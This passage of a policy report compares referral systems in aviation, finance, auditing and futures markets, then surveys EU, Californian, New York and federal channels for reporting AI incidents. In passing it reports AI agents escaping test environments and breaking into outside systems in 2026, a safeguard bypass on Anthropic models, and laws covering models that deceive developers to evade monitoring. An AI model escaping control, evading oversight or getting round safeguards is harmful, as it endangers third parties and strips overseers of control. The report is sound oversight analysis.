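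1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the necessary qualifications or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement case in the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

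The returned strip supplies that proof. According to AOPA, pilots often file a report to get the waiver, so the FAA gives up some penalties for honest mistakes and learns why pilots make them. Someone who broke a rule on purpose gains much less by reporting. The system is therefore better at finding confusing procedures than misconduct, and is closer to referring a design flaw than to referring a suspected violation.

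Once the strip has gone back, the reporter is anonymous and investigators cannot ask them anything more. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports about one airport might mean more danger there or just more pilots who know about the waiver.

### Trading firms and banks: report it and don't warn the client

Article 16 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires trading venues to report orders and trades that could constitute insider dealing or market manipulation. Brokers and other firms that professionally arrange or carry out trades must do the same when they have a reasonable suspicion. Both must report to the national regulator "without delay." The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reproduces the article in its *Report on Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025).

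Suppose a client who normally buys government bonds puts most of her savings into a small company two days before its takeover is announced. Her broker can check her past trades, and that may be enough to report her. The broker doesn't have to find out who tipped her off, and it isn't allowed to tell her about the report or ask her questions that would reveal it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (European Commission, 2016) sets out the reporting procedures and the form.

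United States banks have a similar duty under the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. It has 30 days to file after detecting the activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The bank sends the report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and may not tell the customer about it. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over what it reports.

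Neither system has an equivalent of the market monitor's duty to desist. A bank keeps watching the account and files again if the activity continues. It can also share information with other institutions through a voluntary program, which more than 7,200 had joined by fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators can also follow up by asking thousands of institutions whether they hold a suspect's accounts, and they sent 1,065 such requests that year through a separate program.

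Under FERC's rule, a monitor's questions can alert a company, as the California monitor's questions alerted Terra-Gen. The European ban on warnings addresses this problem. Under it, the monitor would have had to work from the market data alone, without hinting at a report. The drawback is that a company with a good explanation would have had no early chance to give it.

### How many reports are too many

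The numbers of reports vary widely. Regulators in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area received 5,981 suspicious-transaction reports in 2024, 8 percent fewer than in 2023. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority received 3,806 in 2025, according to its monthly breakdown, and more than four-fifths concerned insider dealing. American financial institutions filed about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

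Much of that gap arises because the American reports cover fraud, drug money and many other crimes, while the European ones cover only market abuse. The American count also depends on the method. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives 4.1 million for the calendar year. The difference may come from follow-up and corrected reports, which Thomson Reuters estimates would add about 20 percent to the official count.

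American banks have a strong incentive to report too much, because a missing report can bring a penalty while a useless one takes only some staff time. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, most of it on TD Bank, which had failed to report suspicious transactions, among other violations. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes this "defensive filing" mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners. It quotes Horton, an official in the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS): "If everything is important, then nothing is important." In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance meant to cut unnecessary filings, as JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains.

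The number of useless reports is harder to estimate, because a report that nobody reads when it is filed might be useful years later. Of the investigations that the IRS's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, usually a suspicious activity report. But in 88.6 percent of the investigations, the main subject appeared in at least one filing under the act, a category that also includes routine reports of large cash transactions. Investigators seem to use the filings mostly as a database to search once they have a name. Authorized users made more than 63.9 million searches that year.

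The IRS also describes teams in 94 federal judicial districts that meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them to agencies, so some reports get attention without anyone searching for them. The teams seized assets worth $385.4 million between fiscal 2023 and 2025.

Still, an appearance in a filing does not prove that the filing helped. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that financial institutions wanted more feedback on whether their reports were useful. It also criticized the design of the Justice Department's statistics on the subject. So there is good evidence that banks have a reason to over-report and that investigators feel overloaded, but very little on what share of the reports is unnecessary.

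European regulators have a milder version of the problem. The number of reports rose from 4,634 in the last year of the old rules to 10,653 in 2017, after the EU extended the reporting duty to trading venues and to orders as well as completed trades. *Suspicious transaction and order report (STOR)*, a reference page on carbon trading, gives these figures, which include Britain. In October 2025, the Dutch regulator said that firms were sending more reports but that their quality still needed improvement, according to RegAlert's *AFM Market Watch 4* (2025).

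FERC's staff can read each of the 22 referrals that market monitors made in fiscal 2025 and call the monitor about it, which FinCEN could not do with 4.8 million reports. The higher standard of evidence for a referral and the small number of monitors probably both help keep referrals few.

### Auditors: management first, then the board, then the regulator

Auditors check a company's financial statements for investors, and the company pays them. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, tells them what to do if they come across a possible illegal act. The text in the U.S. Code has them raise it inside the company before it reaches the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

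1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred, and considers its effect on the financial statements.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor informs management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. If the act has a material effect on the statements and senior management still does not fix it, the auditor reports to the full board. This applies only if the failure would probably make the auditor change its standard report or resign.
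4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day of the board receiving that report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within one more business day.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a company won a large contract with a bribe, and management refuses to correct the accounts. If the board gets the auditor's report on Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to tell the SEC. If the auditor has seen no notice by then, it must send the SEC its report by the end of Wednesday. The auditor still has to send the report if it resigns.

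The deadlines are short only near the end of the process. In the earlier steps, the auditor must act "as soon as practicable", and management gets time to take "timely and appropriate" action, but the statute does not specify how many days.

This procedure warns the subject at every step, whereas a suspicious activity report is kept secret from its subject. A warning makes sense when the company can still correct its accounts, but less so when management could destroy the records of a bribe. An auditor also has to investigate more than a market monitor before reporting, because it must decide whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred.

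Investors and the company cannot sue the auditor over what it says in a report to the SEC. If the auditor willfully fails to report, the SEC can impose a civil penalty. The statute also limits the company's influence over its auditor, although the company still pays the auditor's fees. Independent board members choose the auditor and set those fees, the lead partner must rotate off after five years, and the audit firm may not sell the company certain other services. If the company hires a member of its audit team as chief executive or chief financial officer, the audit firm cannot audit the company until a year has passed. FERC's ethics rules have no comparable waiting period for a monitor's analysts.

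Auditors rarely reach the last steps. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) puts the average at about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total. The SEC attributes the low number to the high threshold. It also argues that the duty gives auditors leverage to make management correct illegal acts. If so, the count leaves out some of the duty's best results, the cases where management corrected the act and no report was filed.

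The same figure could also arise because auditors avoid concluding that a client has done something illegal and material. The reports are not public, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is closer to the truth. Either way, a company that fixes its accounts at the last minute can keep the matter from reaching the SEC by this route. This is a large gap for a regulator that wants to know about every serious incident, including those the company has already dealt with.

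### Futures exchanges: the monitor that can punish

A futures exchange has the widest powers of these monitors. Traders there buy and sell contracts whose value depends on things like the future price of wheat or oil. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, makes each exchange police its own market. *Compliance With Rules* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations (17 CFR Part 38), requires an exchange to be able to detect and investigate violations of its rules and impose sanctions.

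The exchange gets its power through consent, since it must require every member and market participant to accept its jurisdiction before they can trade. It must also have authority to examine the books and records of its members and of anyone under investigation, a right that an electricity market monitor does not have.

Exchange staff must open an investigation if CFTC staff request one or if there is a reasonable basis for finding that a violation may have occurred or will occur. They normally have 12 months to finish and must write a report whatever they conclude. They can send the same trader only one warning letter for the same violation in any 12 months, which stops an exchange from giving a good customer one warning after another. The exchange can also cancel trades or adjust prices when a malfunction or an error disrupts the market.

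CME Group's *Market Surveillance* describes how a large exchange company divides the work between surveillance and enforcement teams. The surveillance team can close a case, send a warning letter or, for certain violations, impose a fixed fine. It refers cases that call for formal discipline to the separate enforcement team. Federal rules also keep compliance staff off the panels that decide disciplinary cases, so even here the people who find a violation do not make the final decision on serious punishment.

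The CFTC lets exchanges act first but can step in. In May 2025, social media videos appeared to show a political candidate betting on his own candidacy on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. Kalshi's compliance staff contacted him the same day, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). Kalshi announced his case and another in February 2026. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* says no exchange had brought such a case over an event contract before. The CFTC responded by stressing its "full authority" over illegal trading, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Advisory On Prediction Market Trading Practices* (2026).

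An exchange has a conflict of interest because it earns money from the people it polices. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites economic literature on why an exchange may enforce its rules anyway. Ordinary users have a reason to leave if they think they are constantly trading against insiders. The exchange's incentive to enforce is strongest for misconduct that users can see. It has less reason to pursue a profitable large trader whose manipulation nobody else has noticed.

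The rules partly address this. Enforcement staff may not be members of the exchange or take direction from anyone who trades there. The CFTC also audits exchanges, and in one audit its staff examined a year of an exchange's surveillance and interviewed people on site. The CFTC's *Requirements for Designated Contract Markets and Swap Execution Facilities Regarding Governance* (March 2024) proposed further safeguards against conflicts of interest, including an oversight committee and a chief regulatory officer at each exchange.

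### When a monitor should investigate

The table sets these designs beside the market monitor.

| Monitor | Who reports | What triggers a report or case | What the monitor may investigate | Whom it may tell | What protects the reporter or monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Anyone, voluntarily | An actual or potential safety problem | Almost nothing beyond asking the reporter for details | The FAA and the public, without names; other authorities, with names, for crimes and accidents | Anonymity and a limited waiver of penalties |
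| EU trading firms and venues | The firm or venue | Orders or trades that could be market abuse | Its own records and trading data | The national regulator, never the subject | Secrecy toward the subject |
| US banks | The bank | Suspected crime, generally from $5,000 | Its own records, before and after reporting | FinCEN and law enforcement, never the subject | Immunity from lawsuits, and secrecy |
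| Company auditors | The company first, then the auditor | A likely illegal act that is material and that management has not fixed | Company accounts and related records | Management, the board, then the SEC | Immunity from private lawsuits over the report to the SEC |
| Futures exchanges | Exchange staff | A reasonable basis for finding that a violation may have occurred | Members' books and records, through to a sanction | The trader, the CFTC, and other exchanges under sharing agreements | Staff free of traders' control; traders' consent to its jurisdiction |
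| Electricity market monitor | The monitor | Reason to believe a violation occurred, with enough credible information | Market data and voluntary answers, until the referral | FERC, privately | Independence rules, but no guaranteed contract |

Nobody has tried several of these designs in the same industry and compared the results, so the conditions that favor each one are inferred from how the systems work.

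Scarce expertise is a good reason to let the monitor investigate. If only the monitor's staff can interpret the evidence, telling them to stop investigating leaves the case with people who can't understand it. FERC has its own analysts who can take over. A regulator without such analysts could direct the monitor to continue after a referral, but it would have to know enough to give sensible directions.

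Another reason to let monitors investigate is that some evidence disappears quickly. FERC could still act on the late referral about Digi Power, but a trader can delete a video or a message in a minute. Kalshi contacted the candidate without having to wait for a regulator. But the first call could prompt someone to destroy the remaining evidence, so the monitor should copy the records before it asks any questions.

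A third reason is that the regulator may be weak or overloaded. Latham & Watkins' *Why Prediction Market Regulation Is At Major Inflection Point* reports that applications to run exchanges more than doubled in a year. The CFTC has to supervise every exchange it approves, so it could hardly investigate every suspicious bet itself. But a regulator too weak to investigate may also be too weak to notice a monitor protecting its own customers, so this argument holds only if somebody still audits the monitor.

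Conflicts of interest are a reason to have monitors only refer incidents. A monitor that depends for its income on the organization it monitors can spend a year on a lenient investigation and then close it. If it must report early, a regulator without that conflict can examine the evidence. Banks have much the same conflict, since the people they may have to report are their own customers. The law requires banks to report suspicions and penalizes them when they don't, which is partly why they file so many defensive reports.

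Investigations that need coercive powers should also stay with a public authority. An exchange can demand a trader's books because the trader agreed to this in return for market access, but it has no such agreement with a friend who gave the trader a tip. Forcing outsiders to testify or searching their homes requires legal authority and a court that can review its use. A private monitor should not get these powers just because it noticed a problem first.

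The final reason to refer a case is that the penalty may be severe. If an exchange is wrong to send a warning letter or impose a small fixed fine, the damage is limited. A prison sentence or an order like the $1.1 billion one against American Efficient needs evidence that will hold up in court, and an early interview by a private monitor could spoil that evidence. Even NASA, which takes great care to protect the people who write to it, passes on reports of crimes with the names attached.

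These conditions often conflict. A monitor may be the only body with the right expertise and also depend on the subject for its income. In that case it makes sense to split the investigation between the monitor and the regulator. The monitor could preserve and analyze the technical records immediately, even after making a referral, but leave interviews and demands for private messages to the regulator. FERC's default of stopping both kinds of work is stricter than necessary when the monitor's analysis would not alert anyone or duplicate the regulator's work.

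## Legal channels for referrals about AI

A monitor can refer a case only if an authority will receive it. Electricity monitors refer cases to FERC, which can demand records and impose penalties. The closest counterpart for AI is in the European Union, where a panel of outside experts can formally warn a regulator about an AI model. California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report on themselves, but no US federal agency is responsible for receiving referrals about AI.

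### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are used by other companies to build products. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk." According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

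Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The Commission appointed its 60 members on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, according to the European Commission, and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel's most important power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

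- A general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
- A model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

The alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts, and the panel's reasons. It doesn't have to name a broken rule or show that anyone was harmed, so it is closer to a market monitor's referral of a design flaw than to a referral of a suspected violation.

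Suppose three members of the panel discover that a chatbot sold across Europe will explain how to disable the pumps at a common type of water plant. They can start work on an alert without asking the AI Office. But *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's detailed rules, requires a majority of the members to approve the alert. On a panel of 60, the three would need 28 more votes.

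The AI Office then has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The office can ask for more information before it decides, which makes the alert incomplete again. If it decides to use its powers, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel's secretariat then chooses three experts to advise the Commission on what to do.

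### How the panel gets information

The three experts in the example could test the chatbot themselves, because anyone can use it. They could not find out the same way whether the company already knew about the problem. The panel has no regular access to companies' data and no power to demand documents. Article 91(3) of the Act lets it ask the Commission to demand them, in several steps:

1. A rapporteur, the expert in charge of a task, writes a request. It must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.
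2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, authorizes the request.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
4. If it agrees, the Commission may demand the information from the company.
5. The rapporteur promises to use the information only for the stated purpose and explains how the experts will protect it. The AI Office can still withhold the information if it foresees a security risk.

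Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read what the company sends, and only for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, but if the case for an alert depends on the company's documents, at least 28 of the 31 members who vote for the alert will not have seen them. They would have to trust the judgment of three colleagues, who may not be free to describe the evidence in detail.

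The panel can also hold a hearing if at least three members ask for one. But the secretariat must publish the participants and conclusions, so a hearing is a poor way to look into a weakness that someone could exploit.

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies it to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and anything that could harm an investigation. Panel members also sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss them for breaking it. These rules protect companies well, but unlike FERC's rule on design flaws, they don't separate out findings that could help someone exploit a flaw if more widely known.

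### How independent the panel is

Panel members must publish a declaration of their interests, and they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A company that dislikes an alert therefore cannot fire the people behind it, whereas MISO could tell its monitor that it would not pay for certain work.

The panel depends more on the AI Office, which supplies its secretariat jointly with the Commission's research center. The Commission appoints the rapporteurs, and only a rapporteur can request information from a company. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who prepares an alert on their own initiative is unpaid. This is a weaker form of the pressure that MISO applied, because most members have other jobs. Still, a panel of busy academics will probably spend most of its time on work the AI Office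 requests.

Some members may also know things they cannot share. Hjalmar Wijk, for example, co-wrote an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator who learns something alarming under a confidentiality agreement with a company is still bound by that agreement as a panel member.

### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

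- **Demand information.** The Commission can require documents under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.
- **Evaluate a model.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. It can ask for access to the model's source code.
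- **Order changes.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.
- **Impose fines.** The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also applies to a company that gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

An alert does not oblige the AI Office to use any of these powers. A recital in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations." But recitals only help to interpret a law, and Article 90 provides that the Commission "may" act.

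The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29, less than a month after gaining the power to send them. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. She said about 20 companies received separate requests about copyright and training data, while Mondaq gives more than 30.

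The safety requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

On Friday, November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. She said the companies had been filing incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes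 don't know what their agents are doing.

Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said investigations could follow. News reports that have called these steps an investigation therefore used the word loosely.

### No published alert so far

There is no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert by December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, reports that members contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, but mentions no alert. The panel's rules don't specifically require alerts to be published, so the panel may have issued one without announcing it.

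Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, until its own powers took effect a year later. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

Since then, the panel has worked mainly as an adviser. It held a special meeting with Virkkunen on October 9 about models escaping control, and the AI Office used the panel's questions. An alert about the same incidents would have added little, because the office already knew about them and had started asking questions. Alerts should matter more when the panel notices something the office has missed, which hasn't visibly happened yet.

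### The panel and the market monitor compared

| Point | Electricity market monitor | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to refer | The monitor | A majority of up to 60 experts |
| Duty | Must refer | May send an alert |
| Trigger | Reason to believe that a violation has occurred, with enough credible information, or that a fixable design flaw exists | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model qualifies as one with systemic risk |
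| Access to data | Complete access to the grid operator's market databases | Case by case, through the Commission |
| After the referral | Must stop work on a suspected violation, but not on a design flaw | No duty to stop; three experts advise if the AI Office acts |
| Regulator's deadline | None | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Secrecy | Always for violations; for design flaws only if someone could exploit them | General duties of confidentiality |
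| Who pays | The grid operator | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests |

The largest difference between the California monitor and the EU panel is their access to data. The monitor already had the data showing that Terra-Gen's batteries were going out of service at suspicious times, while the panel has to suspect something before it can ask for the data that would confirm it. The EU arrangement may work for dangers that experts can discover by testing a public model, but it works badly for anything that happens inside a company.

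The panel also has more discretion than a market monitor, which must refer the violations it finds. The panel breaks no rule if 31 members cannot agree or nobody finds the time to write an alert.

The EU's system handles alerts better after referral than FERC's rule does. The AI Office must decide by a deadline what to do with an alert, even if it decides to close it, and the people handling the case can still draw on the panel's expertise. FERC's rule provides for neither. The panel also needs a duty to desist less, because it cannot question a company or demand its records on its own authority.

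Adopting FERC's combination of duty and access would improve the EU model. The Commission could give a few panel members regular access to incident reports and require them to draft an alert when they find credible evidence of a serious risk. The full panel would then have to vote on each draft.

### Whether the law covers tests

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. This exemption matters because most of the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

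A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test, but will if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as the Commission believes happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree and read the exemption as covering the whole episode.

The Commission's reading makes practical sense, since a break-in harms its victim just as much if the attacker was supposed to be in a test. But under this reading, the Commission's authority depends on where an escaped agent goes. If the same safety failure lets two agents escape, and one attacks a French company while the other attacks a company with no business in Europe, the law might cover only the first. A court may eventually have to settle the point. Until then, a monitor inside a company cannot be sure that a near miss during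 testing falls within the AI Office's powers.

### What companies must report in the EU

AI companies also have to report their own incidents. Article 55 requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to tell the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay." The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

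Article 55 doesn't set a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply, does:

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
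| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains the deadlines. Meta had not signed as of July 2026, so it has not promised to meet these deadlines, though it still has the general duty to report quickly.

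People can disagree about whether the definition covers incidents that cause little visible damage. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Hennis, who writes for a training company, argues that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI filed. Reporting when in doubt is helpful, but a regulator cannot count on every company to do it. The market monitor's trigger partly avoids this problem because the monitor must refer a suspected violation even if it did little harm.

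Article 73 instead covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report an incident to the national authority where it happened, normally within 15 days. This duty will have little effect for now because, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the rules for most high-risk systems will not apply until December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products will not apply until August 2, 2028.

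The split between authorities could leave a monitor unsure where to send a referral. Suppose a German company builds a hiring agent on an American model, and the agent starts reading applicants' private email. If the model caused the problem, the case belongs with the AI Office, but if the German company's own software did, it probably belongs with a national authority. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents complicate this division and could delay intervention. If the authorities shared one entry point and decided among themselves who takes each case, the monitor would not have to guess.

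### Other ways to reach the AI Office

An evaluator who is not on the scientific panel cannot send a qualified alert. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three other channels that the AI Office offers:

- A complaints tool is open to individuals and organizations, who must identify themselves. It doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, which include the duty to report serious incidents.
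- A channel for "downstream" companies, which build products on someone else's model, does accept such complaints.
- A whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees and contractors. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

Of the three tools, only the whistleblower tool would suit an embedded evaluator at a model developer, but it was designed for individuals who fear retaliation and is an odd channel for an organization whose job is to report. An evaluator that openly monitors a company needs to show who it is and what it had access to, because much of its evidence's credibility depends on this. The tool also doesn't require the evaluator to report or override a confidentiality clause in its contract.

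### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

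The definition is narrow. It covers these events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without authorization, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
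- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If an AI agent broke into a company and copied its customer records, the incident would not meet any of the first three conditions unless someone was hurt or the damage reached the catastrophic level. Otherwise, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth condition describes. The law therefore leaves out many incidents that would give an early warning.

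Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The law exempts developers' incident reports and these summaries from public records requests. The office will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents every year, starting in 2027. It has no power under SB 53 to investigate developers the way FERC investigates power companies. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

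SB 53's reporting system must also accept reports from members of the public, so an outside evaluator could report to the state today if its contract with the developer allowed it. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. A small amendment could require it to review reports from qualified evaluators too, which would give California something close to a referral channel.

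New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the agreed version, large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

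| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority | Normally 15 days at most | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
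| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the largest models | State | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Under all three laws, the company first decides whether it has noticed an incident and whether the incident is serious enough to report. It can be penalized for a late or missing report, but only if somebody else finds out. Governments have already complained about learning of incidents late, and a monitor with its own duty to refer would give them a second source.

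### State laws on outside assessors

Some states have considered using private assessors to check AI companies. An assessor could become a referral-only monitor if the law required it to report its findings to the state, but two California bills from 2025 show that proposals for private assessors don't automatically include this requirement.

SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Each year, the organizations would have sent the attorney general and the legislature a report with combined results and the corrections they had required. These reports would have shown the state how the system was working, but they are a poor way to report a dangerous model, because an organization that discovered one in February could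 have waited until the next annual report to disclose it.

The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enroll with the state before carrying out certain audits and allowed the public to report auditors' misconduct to the state. Auditors would have given their reports to the audited company, with no duty to tell the state about problems they found with the AI.

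Illinois, with SB 315, and Connecticut, with a verification pilot planned for 2027 to 2030, have also turned to outside assessors. Critics object that developers may get to choose who verifies them. If a state wants referrals, the wording of the reporting duty matters just as much, because a certificate, a published summary or an annual report cannot replace a referral. The law should name the office that receives a serious finding, set a deadline in days, and override any contract that forbids the assessor from reporting it.

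### Where a referral could go in Washington

Congress has not given any federal agency the role over AI that FERC has in electricity. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe and Asia to see who can halt a dangerous system. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. He found that US state laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not give anyone the power to interrupt an AI system.

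The federal government has acted even without such a law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other companies' models had comparable abilities. The government did not publish a specific national-security finding. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter against the bypass, with the last stage on July 1.

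A referral procedure would help both sides in a case like this. A written referral would have described the bypass, its likely consequences and a possible remedy, much as FERC requires for a design flaw. The government could have kept the dangerous details secret and still given Anthropic a specific claim to respond to. Instead, an export rule designed for another purpose shut out every user over a problem that a new filter addressed within weeks.

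Several federal bodies could receive a report from an AI monitor today, but each covers only part of the subject:

| Body | What a monitor could send | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Evidence that a company misled people about safety or treated consumers unfairly | Consumer-protection powers, with no duty to answer a referral |
| Justice Department | Evidence of a computer break-in or fraud | Needs a possible crime, which is hard to establish if no person intended the break-in |
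| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Technical findings about a model's dangerous abilities | Works through voluntary agreements with companies and cannot punish them |
| Commerce Department | Evidence of a national-security risk | Export controls are a blunt tool, as the June order showed |

The FTC is the closest of these to a regulator that could investigate. Reuters reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents, so it could follow up on a monitor's evidence. But it would have to bring the case under laws on deception and unfairness. If a company had honestly warned that its agents might escape, and one did, the FTC might have little basis for a case.

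Executive Order 14,409, issued in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That helps with hackers, but it fits less well when an agent breaks into a computer during a test without being told to. The order also does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble parts of the market monitor's design, particularly reporting to the board instead of management. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it cannot by itself require an auditor to report a finding to the government or the government to respond.

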